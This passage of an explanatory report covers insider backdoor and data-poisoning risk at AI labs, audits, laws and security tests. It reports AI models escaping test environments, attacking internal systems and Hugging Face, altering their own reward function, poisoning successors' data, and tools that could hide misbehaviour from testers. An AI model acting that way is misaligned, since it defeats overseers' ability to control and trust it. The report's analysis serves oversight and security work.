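Such faults can also do harm. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment, attack internal systems and change its own reward function. It had not behaved as dangerously before this training. An insider might therefore make a model less safe just by keeping bad tasks in the training mix, although the resulting behaviour would appear in many situations and be easier to notice than a response to a secret trigger.

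### How Anthropic rates the risk

The August risk report calls the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" low and discusses this claim in less than a page. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi explains that misalignment counts as engineered if a person or an AI system caused it on purpose, for example by poisoning data.

Most of the report's argument about misalignment concerns AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative, and it covers eight ways this could happen. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed the same kinds of danger in its review of an earlier Anthropic report. One of these dangers is that a model poisons the training data of its successors. The same act by a human employee would fall under the short discussion of engineered misalignment.

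In that earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic assessed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV quotes the company as expecting backdoors from intentional data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". This fits the poor results of most audits that do not start with a clue to the trigger. It does not necessarily contradict the low rating. For misalignment that arises by accident, Anthropic breaks risk into three factors, and the same approach works for a planted backdoor:

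risk = *P* × *H* × *U*,

where *P* is the probability that the backdoor exists, *H* is the harm it would be expected to cause and *U* is the share of that harm that the company would fail to prevent. If audits seldom catch backdoors, *U* is close to 1 unless another safeguard limits the harm. A low rating then has to depend mainly on a small *P* or a limited *H*. The value of *P* depends on who has access and whether any of them wants to misuse it, and outsiders have little information about either.

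*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the case for the low rating unsatisfying. The blogger thezvi thinks the report is valuable and reveals more than Anthropic had to, but doubts that the company's monitoring would detect serious trouble. He points out that Anthropic did not notice the tests that accidentally had internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

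### Wide access at OpenAI

Reuters published a report on OpenAI's security in early November 2026, a few weeks after the arrest of one of the company's engineers over a hidden recorder. The Indian Express carried the report. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to the report, some staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

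Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Staff also kept research documents on GitHub and Slack.

OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights or all of its code. The company and one of the five sources say it has restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts can be true, since a repository can hold most of a company's code without its most important secrets.

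The complaints are mostly about read access, which does not necessarily let someone change code. Wide read access can help an insider study the filters, but it can also help colleagues notice tampering. To judge the risk of a backdoor, an outsider would need to know who could change OpenAI's training data, graders and checkpoints, which the article does not establish.

Three people said that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models, and that the company did not always check these changes for security problems. Someone who could alter a testing tool might hide a model's bad behaviour from the people responsible for finding it. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

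The New York Times had reported a related complaint in September, in an article that DT Next ran as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Two employees had told executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took security concerns seriously but needed "to move faster".

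OpenAI has since assigned more people to securing its internal systems. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, now leads the effort. One source told Reuters that in August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. A company in close competition gives up a lot by doing this, so the move is better evidence of intent than a policy document. It does not show which systems the engineers have secured.

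Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces a post in which OpenAI also announced another round of internal security work and raised its rewards to as much as $172,000 for outsiders who report flaws. Such rewards mainly help to keep intruders out, since an employee with permission to edit a dataset can do so without exploiting a flaw.

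Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, doubts that any leading company will put security first. He wrote that the leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, companies will adopt the easy controls on data and checkpoints long before those that delay research.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing insiders. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. This wording clearly covers an engineer who secretly edits a few neurons, but less clearly covers one who poisons the training data, because an authorised training run then changes the weights.

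The law also requires developers to explain how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their models, as quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly identical wording. Neither law sets a minimum standard, so a developer could satisfy this requirement by publishing a weak plan.

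The largest developers normally send their assessments of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. One adviser reviews them, and the office cannot order a company to change anything. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies objected. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks the law, including by not following its own published plan. New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations, which could specify what companies must report.

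A company that discovered a dormant backdoor might not have to report it to California, because SB 53 treats an unauthorised change to a model's weights as a reportable incident only if the change results in death or injury. Transformer reports that the attack on Hugging Face may not have been reportable under any of the three states' laws either. Public records of incidents are therefore likely to miss backdoors that companies find before anyone is harmed.

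Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which from January 2028 requires independent auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are good. If the garden centre's plan required two people to approve every training file, an auditor could ask who approved Ana's. But almost any procedure would satisfy a plan that required only "appropriate review", so companies have a reason to keep their plans vague unless customers or regulators reward precise ones.

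Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commit to setting security goals that cover insider threats. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance.

The American defence authorisation act for 2026 addresses tampering more directly. It requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering insider threats, data poisoning and tampering as well as theft. The department can enforce such requirements through its contracts, but they would bind only its suppliers.

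### Tests by outsiders

Security researchers have recently broken into some of these companies' systems. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared code repository. In late October, another company, Cathedral Systems, said it had entered Anthropic's systems and read Slack channels in which staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records. In a post that Mediafax reproduces, OpenAI announced a partnership with Cathedral, whose researchers will help test OpenAI's defences during its next round of security work.

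Break-ins like these could give an outsider an insider's access. But the published accounts do not say whether the researchers could have changed a training file, or whether a second person would have had to approve the change. The researchers tested how hard it was to get in, but only partly tested what someone could do once inside.

Anthropic also built an automated system to look for ways past the safety classifiers that block requests about biological weapons, and compared its results with the best that paid outsiders had found. In 24 comparisons, which Anthropic ran and judged itself, the system did better in 23 and tied in one. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Regular tests of this kind could expose a classifier that an insider had made generally weaker, but they would be much less likely to find a trigger known only to the insider.

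Independent reviewers have had little access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a procedure for external review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, may request such a review, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report. METR staff did review the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they relied only on the company's internal version of the report. They could therefore assess Anthropic's reasoning, but not whether the controls described in the report were working.

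Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say the process did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. The company has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access.
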